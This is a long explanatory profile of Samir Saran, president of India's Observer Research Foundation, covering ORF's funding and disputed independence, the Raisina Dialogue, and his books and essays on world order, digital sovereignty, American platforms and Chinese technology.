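# Samir Saran on technology, artificial intelligence and world order

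## Who Samir Saran is, and what ORF and the Raisina Dialogue do

Samir Saran is an Indian writer on foreign policy and technology and the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Webindia123's *China represents a clear and present danger* (2026), an interview with the news agency ANI from November of that year, still lists him as president. He also curates the Raisina Dialogue, an annual geopolitics conference that ORF organises with India's Ministry of External Affairs. His books and articles cover the weakening of the postwar institutions and the companies and states whose technology much of public life now relies on. Since about 2023, a growing share of them has been about artificial intelligence.

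Saran uses the term "liberal international order", which means the institutions and rules that states built after 1945 under American leadership, such as the UN, the IMF and the trade system. The Global South is the developing and emerging countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political group. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to set and enforce its own rules for the data, platforms and infrastructure its people use. In much of his work, Saran asks whether the Global South can gain a larger say in world affairs while foreign companies run the systems its citizens use every day.

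Saran studied electrical engineering at the Manipal Institute of Technology and media at the London School of Economics, according to his World Economic Forum profile, which also mentions doctoral studies at the Global Sustainability Institute in Britain. Before ORF he worked for Reliance Industries, a conglomerate and ORF's largest Indian donor. His biography on the site of Engage4more, a speakers' agency, lists telecoms, fibre, retail, petrochemicals, media and power among the businesses he worked in there, along with seats on joint government and industry committees on intellectual property and broadcasting rules. He therefore came to technology policy from a large Indian company with its own interest in the rules.

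Most of his other posts are in cyber policy or at the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. He founded CyFy, ORF's annual conference on cybersecurity and internet governance. He was formerly a commissioner of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel that drafted norms for how states and companies should behave online, according to the Lowy Institute's *Samir Saran*. At the Forum, he chairs the Global Future Council on Geopolitics and sits on the Global Risks Advisory Board, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Samir Saran*.

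The Chicago Council credits him with five books, including *Pax Sinica* (2019), on China's rise, with Akhil Deo; *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative* (2020), with the politician Shashi Tharoor; and *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), with his ORF colleague Anirban Sarma. Because he co-wrote all three, any given sentence in them may not be his alone.

### ORF

ORF was founded in 1990. It has its headquarters in Delhi, centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata, and affiliates in the Middle East and Washington. The Washington affiliate, ORF America, began work in 2020. ORF's researchers publish papers and commentary, but events are at least as large a part of its work. ORF describes its task as carrying Indian ideas to the forums that shape global debates and bringing those debates to India. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Samir Saran*, his responsibilities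 include giving strategic direction on fundraising, research and the design of conferences.

The link with Reliance is older than ORF. *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a long investigation in the Indian monthly The Caravan, traces it to the 1980s. In 1986 the Indian Express alleged that Reliance had manipulated its share price, evaded duties and broken the limits of a production licence. Dhirubhai Ambani, the company's founder, wanted his own newspaper so he could respond. His son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, which reappeared in December 1989 as the Observer of Business and Politics. Its first editor left within months for a job with the prime minister, and Ambani replaced him with R. K. Mishra, whom he trusted. Mishra later founded ORF. Before then, Ambani had told an interviewer that the government of India was the most important part of a company's surroundings, and that selling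 it ideas mattered more than anything else. The remark doesn't prove what ORF was for, but it explains why journalists have looked so hard at the connection.

### The Raisina Dialogue

The conference takes its name from Raisina Hill, the seat of India's central government, and first met in 2016. Presidents, prime ministers, admirals and generals attend, alongside researchers, executives and journalists. ORF has carried a large share of the cost and organising work, while the ministry has contributed official standing and some of the money, according to The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020). The ministry's funding was modest in the early years. gfiles, an Indian magazine on the civil service, cites a figure given to parliament of Rs 4.46 crore for 2014 to 2020 (44.6 million rupees, or about $535,000 at 2024 rates). ORF's own accounts show almost the same total in project grants from the ministry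 for April 2016 to March 2020.

A curator has influence because he decides what a conference discusses and who speaks, but those choices are not statements of his own opinion. ORF's printed programme for the 2025 edition opens with messages from the minister, the foreign secretary and ORF's chairman. Saran's own statement, a "Curator's Note" he wrote as ORF's president, comes next, followed by the sessions, which present other people's views. When the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, spoke at Raisina in 2023, his appearance showed that ORF thought Russia worth hearing, but not what Saran thought of the war in Ukraine. The programme is also an uncertain guide to Saran's views because the ministry co-organises the event, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether ORF or the ministry wanted a given theme.

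The 2026 Raisina Dialogue opened on 5 March under the title "Saṃskāra: Assertion, Accommodation, Advancement". Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gave the keynote, on a changing global order in which the Global South has more weight and India plays a decisive part. The war in Iran had disrupted flights, and many delegates arrived by improvised routes. According to Asia Media Centre's *Raisina Dialogue 2026 opens in New Delhi* (2026), Saran, speaking as host, joked that he had spent five days as a travel agent, thanked people for coming, and asked them to think for a moment of those in conflict zones.

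AI was prominent on the agenda. The external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, said in his vote of thanks that the forum would look at emerging capabilities such as AI and how strategic thinking was changing with them, according to NewKerala's *Jaishankar at Raisina Dialogue* (2026). NewKerala's preview, *India hosts global leaders as Raisina Dialogue 2026 focuses on AI, security* (2026), listed semiconductor supply chains and India's digital public infrastructure among the topics. The latter refers to shared identity and payment systems that the state provides or backs and others build on. The preview also described India as a "bridge nation" between rich countries and the Global South. That framing suits the ministry's diplomacy well, and it shows how the choice of subjects can favour a conclusion before discussion begins.

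In the opinion piece *Raisina*, Acton (2026), who was in the audience, gave a sceptical account of the AI discussion. Acton argued that people expect each great technology to flatten hierarchies, but it mostly rewards those who were already ahead. Acton's examples were the printing press, which helped the literate and wealthy, and the internet, which helped those who could afford to connect early. Acton saw the same promise being made about AI.

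### Who pays for ORF

ORF publishes two running lists of its contributions, one domestic and one foreign. The totals below add up the quarterly entries in the domestic list and the dated payments in the foreign one.

| Twelve months to March | Donors | Total (Rs crore) | Largest donor (Rs crore) | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Domestic | 27.7 | Reliance, 21.3 | 77% |
| 2025 | Domestic | 37.0 | Reliance, 22.5 | 61% |
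| 2025 | Foreign | 18.5 | Gates Foundation, 4.2 | 23% |
| 2026 | Foreign | 29.5 | Gates Foundation, 19.1 | 65% |

Reliance gave about $2.7 million in both the first of these years and the year to March 2025. Its share fell because other domestic money more than doubled. Across the two lists combined, Reliance supplied about two-fifths of everything ORF declared for the year to March 2025. That fraction probably understates Reliance's importance, because it was the only domestic donor that year to give core funding and general grants; all the others paid for projects. Core money typically pays for salaries and rent, which a think tank can't drop as easily as a project that loses its sponsor.

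The next largest domestic donor that year was the Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which gave Rs 8.5 crore. The Ministry of External Affairs gave Rs 1.6 crore, about 4% of the domestic total. The ministry's grants vary a good deal, and reached Rs 5.2 crore in the previous year, for most of which India chaired the G20 group of large economies. Lockheed Martin, Mastercard and Facebook also donated. Foreign donors include the American, British, Dutch and Australian governments, and Google.

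Some of this money directly funds ORF's work on AI. The MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *Observer Research Foundation*, lists $50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion. ORF also ran a series of preparatory meetings before the India AI Impact Summit. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists Reliance's charitable foundation as the partner for two events in New York in September 2025, and the foreign ministry as the partner for one in Delhi on language models and growth that October. ORF's largest Indian donor and the government department closest to it thus helped organise part of the debate that ORF then published on.

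### The dispute over independence

Critics charge that ORF serves Reliance and that it has become an arm of Indian diplomacy. A 2020 article in The Caravan links the two charges, and its evidence is largely about personal ties. In 2017 Dhruva Jaishankar, the son of then foreign secretary S. Jaishankar, worked at another think tank, Brookings India. Asked about conflicts of interest, he said there was a firewall and pointed out that his father had never spoken at Brookings India's events. His father became minister in May 2019, and Dhruva joined ORF that September to lead its American initiative. In January 2020 the minister launched Saran's new book at an ORF event, and father and son both spoke at Raisina. When the minister published his own book that September, ORF hosted an online discussion of it between him and Saran.

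The younger Jaishankar had himself once treated such closeness as something to avoid, though none of this shows that the minister dictated a paper or that Saran changed a view.

*Is India's government purposely curbing liberal think tanks?* (Kartikeya, 2023), an article for the German broadcaster DW, adds a comparison that seems to me the more telling evidence. In February 2023 the government suspended the foreign-funding licence of the Centre for Policy Research, a respected Delhi institute, and it later cancelled the institute's tax exemption. The centre's lawyer told a court that it was being punished for dissent, and at least 80 staff had left. ORF came under no such pressure. Indian law requires a licence for foreign donations, and the authorities cancelled those of 1,811 organisations between 2019 and 2021. The Rs 29.5 crore that ORF received from abroad in the year to March 2026 therefore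 also depended on official permission, so the ministry's small grants are a poor measure of the government's hold over ORF.

Freedom House, an American monitoring group, downgraded India to "partly free" in 2021, and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden called it an electoral autocracy. In 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the Indian government had approached ORF to prepare its own democracy rating system, and The Wire's *Govt hires ORF to make new democracy ratings index* summarised the report. NITI Aayog, the government's policy body, denied that it was developing any such index. openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative* later dated the assignment to early 2023. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials for ORF's role, although internal documents support the wider claim that the government was preoccupied with its rankings. If the reports are right, this is the most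 serious item on the list, because the government would have chosen a friendly institution to assess its own record. According to The Quint's *India's Democracy Index*, ORF's media officer said it would answer questions in due course.

ORF calls its work non-partisan and independent, but no detailed public reply to these criticisms from ORF or Saran could be found. The nearest thing to a defence in Kartikeya's article came from Alok Bansal, a director of the India Foundation, who said that if ORF was the government's favourite, it had been every government's favourite, because it had the means and the brains to deliver. Bansal has a stake in the matter, since his own foundation has founders close to the ruling party and faces the same charge. His point about earlier governments still has some force, because ORF is decades older than Modi's administration. But an institution could get on with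 every government because it is able, because it is accommodating, or both.

Critics also disagree with one another. To gfiles, the 2025 Raisina Dialogue felt like Jaishankar's fiefdom. *India's public diplomacy falls flat* (Bhadrakumar, 2025), a column by a former Indian diplomat, called the same edition a wasteful extravaganza and wanted an audit. It argued that the event provoked Russia and so failed to serve India's interests, a complaint one would hardly make about a mere mouthpiece.

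Saran has sometimes taken positions against the interests of ORF's donors. Facebook's Indian company gave ORF about Rs 7.3 crore between September 2019 and December 2022, while Saran was attacking the power of American platforms. *ORF too got China fund* (Singh 2020) reported that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata gave Rs 1.76 crore in 2016 and 2017. Huawei gave a smaller sum. Saran still became a severe critic of Chinese technology. These were minor or temporary donors, however. Stronger evidence of independence would be a case in which he opposed Reliance on something that mattered to it, but neither Bansal nor the critics cite one. In the ANI interview of November 2026, he presented Reliance's Jamnagar oil refinery as the model for Indian industry. He argued that refining capacity had given India, which imports most of its energy, influence in the world market, and that the country should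 now do the same with rare earths. The argument may well be sound, since the complex processes about 1.4 million barrels a day, but Saran is a former Reliance employee and ORF still depends on the company for its core funding.

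## 2020: the book with Shashi Tharoor on world disorder and India's role

Saran wrote *The New World Disorder and The Indian Imperative* with Shashi Tharoor, an author and politician who worked at the UN for nearly thirty years and rose to under-secretary-general. They trace the present turmoil in the liberal international order to the inequality of the institutions that the victors of 1945 designed. They argue that India may be the only country with the credentials to write fairer rules.

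Tharoor sits in parliament for Congress, the main opposition party, so the book is not a government text, and its views are those of both men. Tharoor (2025) told an audience in Mumbai that he had supplied the first half of the title and Saran the second, and that the book "sank without trace" because it came out just as Covid arrived. According to *From Alpha Century to Viral World*, the book grew out of ten years of debates at the Raisina Young Fellows programme, which the two men led.

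An opposition politician and the head of a think tank close to the foreign ministry could write such a book together because India's parties differ less over foreign policy than over domestic policy. In IANS's *No BJP or Congress foreign policy, only Indian foreign policy* (2026), a December interview, Tharoor said he appreciated Modi's approach abroad but remained a strong critic of his domestic policies. The Week's *The Tharoor dilemma* (2026) describes how his praise has annoyed his own party.

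### Whom the postwar order served

In the publisher's *An extract from 'The New World Disorder And The Indian Imperative'*, Tharoor and Saran argue that the postwar order served the Atlantic powers, first by holding off the Soviet Union and then by spreading democracy and free trade. They say it left little room for the concerns of newly independent countries. They compare it with the Congress of Vienna, which brought peace to Europe after 1815 while Europeans were colonising Asia.

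Jamir (2020), in *Review*, goes through the book chapter by chapter and lists the five crises that Tharoor and Saran find in global governance: legitimacy, representation, the collective, identity and sovereignty. They argue that the UN has lost legitimacy by intervening in some humanitarian disasters and not others. They call it "intransigent", stuck at one moment in history, but not irrelevant. On climate, rich countries did most of the early damage and now want everyone to share the cost, while they keep most of the technology, money and research that poorer countries need. Tharoor and Saran therefore want a "re-forming" of these institutions, by which they mean rebuilding them around a wider set of interests rather than repairing the old ones.

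Saran and Tharoor attribute the order's decline mainly to the dispersal of power. Europe could impose its norms because it controlled technology, finance and trade, and the United States could do so after 1945 because of its booming economy and its political ideals. No single power now has all of these advantages. Companies and cities also act independently, as American cities did on climate after Donald Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement. Strong leaders exploit their citizens' grievances, real or imagined, and economic nationalism has displaced faith in globalisation. Saran had already made much of this diagnosis on his own in a 2018 article. *India's Role in a Liberal Post-Western World* blamed inequality, nationalist politics, technological disruption and zero-sum geopolitics, and concluded that the liberal order needed new torchbearers in Asia.

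China's GDP rose from $92 billion in 1970 to $13.6 trillion in 2018. Tharoor and Saran call the country the main beneficiary of the liberal order, but also place it at the forefront of those subverting that order. To explain this, they argue that Beijing wants something like the old East Asian tributary system, in which neighbours acknowledged China's superiority, and that it will use coercion to get it. This is their inference, as they partly admit by adding that Beijing may not say so openly.

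### Cyberspace

The chapter on the internet describes the same decline in more detail. The internet spread while the United States had no rival, and its governance followed American preferences for openness, democratic language and market leadership. Das's review for Business Standard, *The pangs of transition*, summarises the book's account of how that arrangement lost support.

It starts with the Arab Spring, the protests that spread through the Middle East from late 2010. Many in the West credited Twitter and Facebook and took the protests as proof that the internet favoured democracy. Authoritarian governments drew the same conclusion, and it alarmed them. In 2011 China, Russia and a few Central Asian states asked the UN secretary-general to circulate their draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security as a formal document of the General Assembly. Tharoor and Saran treat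 this as the first step in a Chinese assault on internet freedom. Then, in 2013, the American contractor Edward Snowden disclosed how widely his own government spied on internet users. In their view, this exposed American hypocrisy and did lasting harm to the ideal of internet freedom that Washington had been defending. China could now argue for "cyberspace sovereignty", meaning a state's control of the internet within its borders, to an audience that had good reason to distrust the American alternative.

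Neither power could write rules that others would trust. In the extract, Tharoor and Saran quote a commentator who expected the deadlock to last and national or regional rules to become normal. The commentator said that Washington opposed any treaty on cyberspace and that the World Trade Organization was struggling to get talks on e-commerce going.

Tharoor and Saran see an opening for India here. Saran (2017) had made the case earlier, when the American regulator announced that it would drop its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. He argued that India, as the largest democracy, had the legitimacy to shape an open internet, and that as a developing country it would look after affordable access, local content and the security of platforms. In the book, he and Tharoor add that Indians, over half of whom are under 27, will need "paychecks, purpose,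 and protection" as automation changes their jobs. Other emerging economies are looking for a similar "digital social contract", so an Indian answer might work elsewhere. However, the diagnosis is stronger than the remedy. Jamir admired the chapter's thoroughness but thought it needed more work on how countries might shape a global regime for the internet. Saran returned to that problem in his later writing on American platforms and Chinese "red tech".

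### What the imperative asks of India

Tharoor and Saran expect the Eurasian landmass, the Indo-Pacific and the melting Arctic to define the century as they run into one another. Countries in these regions are too different to agree on civilisational norms, so any new framework must let them cooperate without such agreement. The two also consider a world with no order, which the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls "G-Zero". They think it would almost certainly end in tragedy, so somebody has to propose new terms.

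The clearest statement of what India should do is in a 2018 essay that Saran wrote alone for BRINK News, *As a Rising Global Power, What Is India's Vision for the World?* In it he proposed a "New Delhi Consensus" and gave India until 2047, the centenary of its independence, to shape an inclusive order. He argued that at home, India must grow fast, meet its development goals as a liberal democracy, and settle a new social contract between the state, industry and civil society. Abroad, it should lead on development, with the receiving countries setting the priorities, and prevent any power from monopolising the global commons.

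The book reuses the phrase "New Delhi Consensus", which Chattopadhyay (2021) reads as a replacement for the Washington and Beijing models in a journal review, *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative*. A second extract, *An Inclusive Ascent* in Open Magazine, also reuses two quotations that appear in Saran's essay, one by former prime minister Manmohan Singh and the other by an unnamed Indian official writing in 1949. This part of the argument probably began with Saran, which fits Tharoor's account of the title.

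Tharoor and Saran argue that India should take on this role because of its position between the Indo-Pacific and Eurasia, its long practice of managing religious and linguistic diversity, and its lack of interest in dominating others. Their main reason is its democracy. China's growth allowed the UN to celebrate its Millennium Development Goals, the targets it had set for 2015. If India did the same for their successors, the Sustainable Development Goals, it would show that a poor and very diverse country can develop under liberal democracy, and others could copy it. India would lead by example rather than by crusade, although by February 2018 it had given $31.91 million to the UN Democracy Fund, the second-largest contribution by any country. Tharoor and Saran also cite India's aid, which follows its partners' priorities, and predict that India will become the first "development superpower",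 an idea Saran has since built on.

Saran and Tharoor also advise India to stay partners with both the United States, its main partner in the Indo-Pacific, and Russia, on which it depends in Eurasia. Walia, in *Rise of strongman politics*, reports that they want a strong partnership with Moscow, cooperation rather than confrontation with China, and careful handling of Washington over Iran and Israel.

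Much of this is a forecast. India qualifies to lead if it succeeds, and in 2020 it had not yet done so.

### What reviewers made of it

An unsigned notice in The Week praised the book as a real blend of reality and reasoned optimism. Das found the cyberspace chapter compelling and thought the new coronavirus supported the claim that security now means more than defence against hostile states. Chattopadhyay thought the prologue's list of turning points between 2016 and 2019 should have included Modi's re-election.

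The serious dispute was over Indian democracy. In August 2019 the government had revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, and that December parliament passed the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which made religion a test for some migrants seeking citizenship. NDTV's *India's Major Role In New World Order*, a summary of a joint interview, noted that India was making headlines for the opposite of what the two men were praising. The Week cited the street protests as evidence of India's commitment to democracy. Walia, who called the book timely, pointed to the crackdown on student protesters and thought India's domestic record would impede its rise. Jamir went further, arguing that such policies were incompatible with liberal internationalism and that being optimistic about India abroad while staying silent about its failings at home could mislead.

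Jamir and Walia have the stronger argument, because a book that offers constitutional democracy as India's main credential can't treat the state of that democracy as a side issue. Freedom House's 2021 downgrade of India strengthened their case. *The world Delhi wants* (Mishra, 2023), a study of official thinking over 25 years, also supports it. Mishra finds that Delhi still wants to reform the 1945 order rather than overturn it, but that it has moved from liberal internationalism to the narrower idea of a "rules-based" order. He traces its unease with liberalism to domestic politics. This shift weakens Tharoor and Saran's portrayal of India as heir to and guarantor of the liberal system, since a government can defend rules without being liberal.

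### Does India have the means?

India can point to more achievements than it could in 2020. In his Mumbai lecture, Tharoor ranked it the world's fourth-largest economy in dollar terms. It had supplied vaccines to more than a hundred developing countries during the pandemic, and 19 countries had signed up for UPI, its instant payment system. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it secured permanent membership for the African Union. The payment system is the best evidence for the book's thesis, because other governments chose to adopt something India had built.

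Yet Tharoor has become more doubtful. In *Updating Panchsheel*, an essay for Open Magazine written after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in late 2025, he borrowed a colleague's description of India as a "swung power", pushed about by decisions in Washington and Beijing. The United States had imposed 50% tariffs on Indian goods while cutting its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. Delhi had long assumed that Washington would value it as a counterweight to China, but Tharoor now says the belief that America would always back India is obsolete. He also describes India's armed forces as overstretched between China and Pakistan.

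Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser whom Tharoor and Saran quote on why democracy can't be imposed, argues in *A New World Order?* (2025) that India has never worked out what part its own region should play in world order. He adds that some Indians think their country can gain power without its neighbours' acquiescence. If he's right, India's central location matters less than Tharoor and Saran suppose.

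The BRICS summit of September 2026 showed India's influence and its limits. BRICS, originally Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, now has 11 members. As host, India got a declaration adopted by consensus although Iran and the United Arab Emirates were at odds over the conflict in West Asia, according to The New Indian Express' *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration 2026, bridges Iran-UAE divide on West Asia* (2026). Srivastava (2026), in *BRICS Delhi Declaration Explained*, describes how this was done by naming no country and blaming nobody on the most divisive issues. The Lowy Institute's *BRICS grits its teeth through a New Delhi breakthrough* credits the group with keeping rivals talking.

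That took diplomatic skill, but it is far from writing binding rules. Tharoor and Saran had in effect explained why. If power is now so dispersed that no state can enforce its vision, India can't either. It can bring countries together and offer systems that others may want.

### Would a more representative order be more stable?

Tharoor and Saran argue that countries don't defend the postwar order because they didn't share equally in its benefits. The states with the most say in that order have been among the worst offenders against it, which casts doubt on what the argument seems to imply, that a fairer order would have more defenders. By their own account, China gained the most and is doing the most to undermine the order, though it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. Tharoor's lecture supplies two more examples, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Russian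 invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which permanent members ignored the UN Charter they had pledged to uphold.

One could reply that these states enjoy a privilege, not fair representation, and that the veto lets them break the rules safely. That is a good argument for abolishing the veto, but in October 2026 India demanded that new permanent members get it too. Its ambassador said that they would be second-class without it, as The New Indian Express' *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be 'second-class'* (2026) reports. A council with more vetoes would represent more of humanity but could deadlock more often. India knows this problem from the reform talks, where it complains that a few countries hold a "disguised, de facto veto", as IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports.

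Menon doubts the premise, arguing that world orders have existed only when one power or a like-minded group was strong enough to impose them, as the Mongols, the European empires and the United States were. If so, the dispersal of power makes any order harder to build, even as it makes wider representation seem fair. He also thinks stability may be overrated, pointing out that a minority government carried out India's 1991 economic reforms during a crisis.

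Menon also provides the best evidence on the other side. He considers the G20 summit in London in April 2009 the last coherent response to a global problem, and credits it with preventing another Great Depression. India, China and Brazil all took part, and none of them belongs to the older G7 group of rich democracies. This is a single case, and fear of a financial collapse had made agreement more urgent, but it shows that a broader group can act. Tharoor and Saran never promised more than that, since they concede that an international order doesn't guarantee peace. Their claim holds up better as one about consent, namely that governments will more readily accept rules they helped to write.

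Even that remains untested for the Security Council. In July 2026 the General Assembly again passed the reform negotiations on to its next session, which IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls an annual ritual. By September the talks had gone on for 18 years, according to Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform*. Menon sees more vitality in the practical rules that let people fly, cross borders, move money and use their phones abroad. India's payment system reached other countries through rules of this kind, without any change to the Council.

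## 2021 to 2025: the case against American platforms and Chinese technology

The 2020 book left open how countries might agree on rules for the internet. Saran returned to the problem on 10 December 2021 in a speech at the Summit for Democracy, which President Joe Biden had convened. In the speech, published as *Digital democracies and virtual frontiers*, Saran (2021) credited social media with briefly narrowing the gap between rulers and the public during the Arab Spring. He named three things that could undo this gain. Platforms profit from hate and falsehood because both hold people's attention. They apply a "Californian" idea of free speech in countries whose laws set other limits. Authoritarian governments exploit freedoms they deny their own people. His example was Peng Shuai, a Chinese tennis star who had accused a former vice-premier of sexual assault. She appeared free and happy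 online while, he said, she was under house arrest.

The following month, Saran (2022) pointed out in *The shaky ground that digital democracies walk on* that lawmakers in the platforms' home countries had reprimanded them, while the larger number of users in developing democracies had no such recourse. He wanted developing democracies to have a say when regulators write the rules and when engineers build ethics into algorithms. Digital sovereignty, as he understands it, therefore also includes influence over how the technology works, but he doesn't want a walled national internet on the Chinese model.

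### Big tech and red tech

*Big Tech vs. Red Tech* (Saran 2022) expanded the speech into an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. ORF lists Shashank Mattoo, then a junior fellow there, as co-author. The essay uses "big tech" to mean a few companies on the American West Coast and "red tech" to mean Chinese technology that serves the aims of the Communist Party. Saran and Mattoo argue that the companies and the Party both pursue their goals with little thought for other countries' constitutions, and that democracies risk being caught between them.

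Saran and Mattoo start with the platforms' power over speech, which they consider unrivalled in history. Twitter and Facebook removed Donald Trump, and platforms rank posts by the engagement they attract, which helped false claims about Covid to spread. No voter or national constitution authorised any of this. American governments eventually brought steel, oil and tobacco companies under control, but those companies were within their reach. A platform operates in a hundred countries and can resist or outmanoeuvre each of their governments. Saran and Mattoo add that the companies switch between acting as private hosts and as public utilities to suit themselves, and insist that they can't be both.

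They argue that China's Communist Party uses facial recognition for surveillance at home, including of the Uighur minority in Xinjiang. They say its diplomats and state media spread disinformation on Western platforms about the origins of Covid, and that the party has interfered in elections in Taiwan. They also object to the large number of proposals that Chinese companies send to the bodies that set technical standards. The best known is "New IP", which Huawei and others promoted at the UN as a replacement for the protocols that carry internet traffic. Analysts feared that its built-in controls would make state interference much easier.

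The third strand is the most original, because a standard can outlast the government that proposed it. It is also the least supported, because Saran and Mattoo give no case in which a standards body accepted a Chinese design with political control built in, and submitting proposals is easier than getting them adopted.

### What "political regulation" means

Saran and Mattoo complain that governments have let industry shape technology rules, so rules are judged by whether things work. They want rules to start from political choices. Citizens would first decide whether privacy is a fundamental right, who owns data, and who may exclude a group or an ideology from public debate, and by what process. Companies would then have to comply with those decisions. Saran and Mattoo expect this to happen anyway, drawing on the innovation scholar Caetano Penna's idea that each technological revolution throws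 institutions into disarray before society reshapes them. They think governments have held back partly because they depend on the Chinese market and partly because they fear splitting the world's technology industry in two.

Saran and Mattoo's model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It binds any company that serves people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a software firm in Bengaluru with customers in Berlin has to follow its rules. Personal data moves freely inside the EU but needs protection when it leaves, which favours countries with similar laws. Many governments have since copied parts of the GDPR, which is known as the "Brussels effect". Saran and Mattoo hope that a group of like-minded democracies could use the same leverage on a larger scale, so that China would have to accept liberal norms or stay outside.

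The GDPR example makes the idea clear, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Saran's position. The GDPR has influence outside Europe because the EU is a rich market that companies don't want to lose. Kenya and Nepal don't have that leverage, and a rule written in Brussels is as foreign to Kenyans as one written in California.

### The two forums

Saran and Mattoo propose two areas where democracies could act together. One is the Digital Stability Board, an idea of Robert Fay, who led CIGI's work on the digital economy. In *A global governance framework for digital technologies*, Fay and Medhora proposed it to the G20 as a counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up during the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty basis, yet it pushed through worldwide reform of bank regulation despite strong opposition. The digital board would coordinate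 standards for data, AI and platforms, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and look for new risks. To find those risks, its staff would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expected the companies to resist but noted that drug and bank regulators already demand similar access. Countries could vary the rules to suit their own values.

The other forum is the D10, a group of ten democracies that British prime minister Boris Johnson proposed in 2020. It would have bought equipment such as 5G networks largely from its own members. Saran and Mattoo also wanted it to penalise states that run influence operations and to work out social media rules that curb false news without stifling expression.

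Neither the board nor the D10 exists. The G20 did not create the board. Fay left his CIGI post in February 2024, according to the credits of CIGI's *The New Monetary Order* (2024). The D10's best chance came in June 2021, eight months before the essay appeared, when Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa took part in the G7 summit in Cornwall at Johnson's invitation. They joined a statement on open societies, but no permanent group followed.

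The two plans also conflict. A board that answers to the G20 answers partly to China and Russia, while the D10 was meant to organise democracies against them. Washington has since become less willing to join either sort of body. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, recounts that at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance, and India and the United States pledged rules that put growth ahead of restriction. The D10's plan for buying from friends has fared better. The pledge between India and the United States came as an addendum to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on supply chains for chips and AI.

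Saran went further in his keynote at Black Hat Asia, a cybersecurity conference, in May 2022. According to PortSwigger's *If democracy is to survive, technology will have to be tamed* (2022), he suggested that the communities a platform serves might elect its board. He also wanted reciprocity with China. Dark Reading's *Black Hat Asia* (2022) describes this as an ultimatum to Beijing to let the world onto its internet or lose access to everyone else's. Platforms had just restricted Russian state media over the invasion of Ukraine, which he took as proof that they could do the same to China if they were willing to give up the Chinese market. Reciprocity would require democracies to block foreign speech at the border, which is what he condemns the Great Firewall for doing.

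### GeoTechnoGraphy

Saran developed these ideas in a book, *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), with Anirban Sarma, deputy director of ORF's Kolkata centre. The title is their word for the way geography, technology and society now reshape one another. In *Navigating the Nexus*, an academic review, Doszpodné Polgár (2026) explains the companion term "cloud societies" as groups that people form online around shared views, which remain rooted in particular places and affect what happens there. Saran and Sarma believe that place still matters a great deal. But the term is easy to misread, and Qadri, in *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, a warm review for the Kashmir Reader, takes it to mean that geographical barriers are losing their relevance.

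In *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, an excerpt adapted for the World Economic Forum, Saran and Sarma trace much of the trouble in digital societies to four flaws.

Saran and Sarma first argue that the places that make technology impose their values on the places that use it. American platforms developed under the First Amendment, which bars the US government from most limits on speech. Saran and Sarma say these platforms have institutionalised a right to offend in countries that restrict speech more.

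The second concerns citizenship. People have rights and duties under a national constitution, but private companies now supply much of the infrastructure they use to trade, argue and organise. Saran and Sarma accuse these companies of ignoring local law. They cite the Indian government's complaint in 2023 that Twitter had refused requests to remove harmful content, and Meta's warning in 2024 that WhatsApp would leave India if the government forced it to break its encryption.

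Innovation and regulation also happen in different places. In 2023 American institutions produced 61 significant AI models, against 21 from the EU and 15 from China, while Europe wrote the strictest laws. Silicon Valley and Brussels therefore set the agenda, and the principles they call "universal" or "trustworthy" reflect a small part of the world. Three years earlier Saran and Mattoo had presented European influence as the example to follow. Saran and Sarma still credit the GDPR with making companies handle data more openly, but they now see Europe's dominance in rule-making as part of the problem.

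The last flaw is a difference in capability. Some countries adopt a technology before they have the institutions to manage it. Thailand banned motorcycle ride-hailing for a time in 2016 because it had no legal framework for it. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a tweet by President Muhammadu Buhari.

Saran and Sarma propose remedies that are milder than their diagnosis. They say they oppose "capitalism on steroids" but not markets, and that they don't advocate "big gov". They want light rules that keep technology from being predatory or exclusive and make it fit local conditions, with governments, companies and civil society taking part. Doszpodné Polgár lists their closing proposals as stronger digital laws, closer cooperation between governments and the industry, and a rethinking of human identity. The book also recommends regulatory sandboxes,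 in which start-ups can test products under supervision, and India's digital public infrastructure as a way to open markets to smaller companies.

Light regulation is an odd prescription for companies that the authors consider too big and fast-moving for many of the usual remedies against monopoly. It is also softer than Saran's position in 2022, when he called for states to take back control. The change may partly reflect Sarma's influence, or the need to write for businesses as well as governments.

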